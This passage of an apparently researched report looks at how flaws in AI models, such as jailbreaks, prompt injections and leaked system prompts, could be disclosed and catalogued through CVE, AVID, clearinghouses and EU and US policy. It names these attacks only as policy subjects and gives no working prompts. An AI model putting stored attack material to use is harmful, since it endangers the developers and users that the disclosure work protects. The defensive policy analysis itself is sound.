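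Gold Eagle could help with bugs in open-source AI tools, and its platform might one day handle model flaws as well. The White House described it as taking in, checking and patching vulnerabilities, which is different from keeping a public catalogue. Two industry efforts already had much the same purpose: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Athena, which the security company Chainguard launched with Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and others. Although Gold Eagle is well funded and meant to reduce duplicated work, it seems to have added another place to report bugs, and a maintainer could now hear about the same bug from three coordinators.

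US policy on flaws in AI itself has so far gone no further than recommendations. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which operators of critical infrastructure would exchange information about threats. Palo Alto Networks notes that the plan also encourages people to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. Such centres usually serve their members, so a warning might reach a power company without becoming a public record.

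European law relies more on legal duties, and Longpre and colleagues cite three examples. The AI Act requires reports of incidents involving high-risk AI systems, the Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure, and the NIS 2 Directive requires the same of operators of critical infrastructure. These laws should make it easier to find someone at a company who will take a report. But the AI Act's duty applies only after harm has occurred, so it wouldn't cover a prompt injection that a researcher had seen only in a test. A report to a regulator also won't appear in a shared catalogue unless the regulator publishes it.

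The EU built its public vulnerability database around CVE identifiers, so the database probably helps little with jailbreaks that CVE leaves out.

### Objections to a shared registry

A store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, but the danger depends on what it holds. CNAs can reserve a CVE identifier before publishing details, and an AI registry could do the same. It could later release the product's name and a precaution while keeping the prompt private. FLARE-AI avoids a central store, although each recipient then has a copy. Longpre and colleagues also warn that people could abuse the sending system if it lacked access controls. The clearinghouse would be the most attractive target because it would hold working attacks on several companies' models. It could delete each prompt after the flaw is fixed, but then nobody there could check whether the attack worked on the next model.

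Rival registries could create duplicates of their own. Many of AVID's reports already overlap with CVE, and a new database's reports probably would too. To limit this, a registry could reuse a CVE identifier whenever one exists and issue new numbers only for the rest. Organizations would still disagree about borderline cases, such as a leaked system prompt that one CNA considers a vulnerability and Microsoft considers out of scope.

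Developers may also refuse to take part because they worry about lawsuits and competitors. Neither Fazelnia and colleagues' database nor GCVE gives them a new reason to share. Outsiders could still record flaws in open models, which anyone can test, and jailbreaks that are already public. But only the developer of a hosted model knows which versions were vulnerable and when it changed a filter, so a registry without developers' help would be better at recording discoveries than repairs. If the clearinghouse could get the dates, publishing each developer's repair times might put some pressure on the slowest developers.

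The work involved could be considerable for small companies. Fazelnia and colleagues' bill of materials has 38 items, including a model's licence, its hyperparameters and its carbon footprint. A start-up with four employees is unlikely to keep all of that up to date. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that large organisations may also find it easier to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. The CVE pilot is easier on small suppliers in one respect, because the AI laboratory must provide the evidence, suggest a fix where it can and answer reasonable questions about alternatives.

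None of the designs resolves NVIDIA's objection that most attacks on models don't correspond to a discrete flaw in one product. FLARE-AI avoids the question by accepting everything, and the clearinghouse avoids it by grading attacks without counting vulnerabilities. A public registry could also avoid it by making each entry a test result, for example that a certain prompt worked on a certain model in 14 of 50 attempts on 3 September. People who disagree about whether that is a vulnerability could still agree that it happened. AVID's individual reports already come close to this format. There would be a great many such entries, and they would be less convenient for a scanner to use.

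Someone would also have to process all the reports. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the CVE Program had published more than 67,000 identifiers in 2026 by 18 September, and that one forecast put the year's total at 96,000. Katie Noble of Intel, who sits on the CVE Board, told a conference in August that she didn't think the programme could keep up. CISA has since published a framework for better records, which includes possible measures but no targets or deadlines. NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes restructuring the whole CVE system.

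This is a reason to be careful about adding thousands of jailbreaks to CVE, but a separate registry would need its own staff and reliable funding. CVE nearly lost its government contract in April 2025, even though it had run for more than 25 years and most of the security industry depended on it. Fazelnia and colleagues don't say who would pay for their registry.
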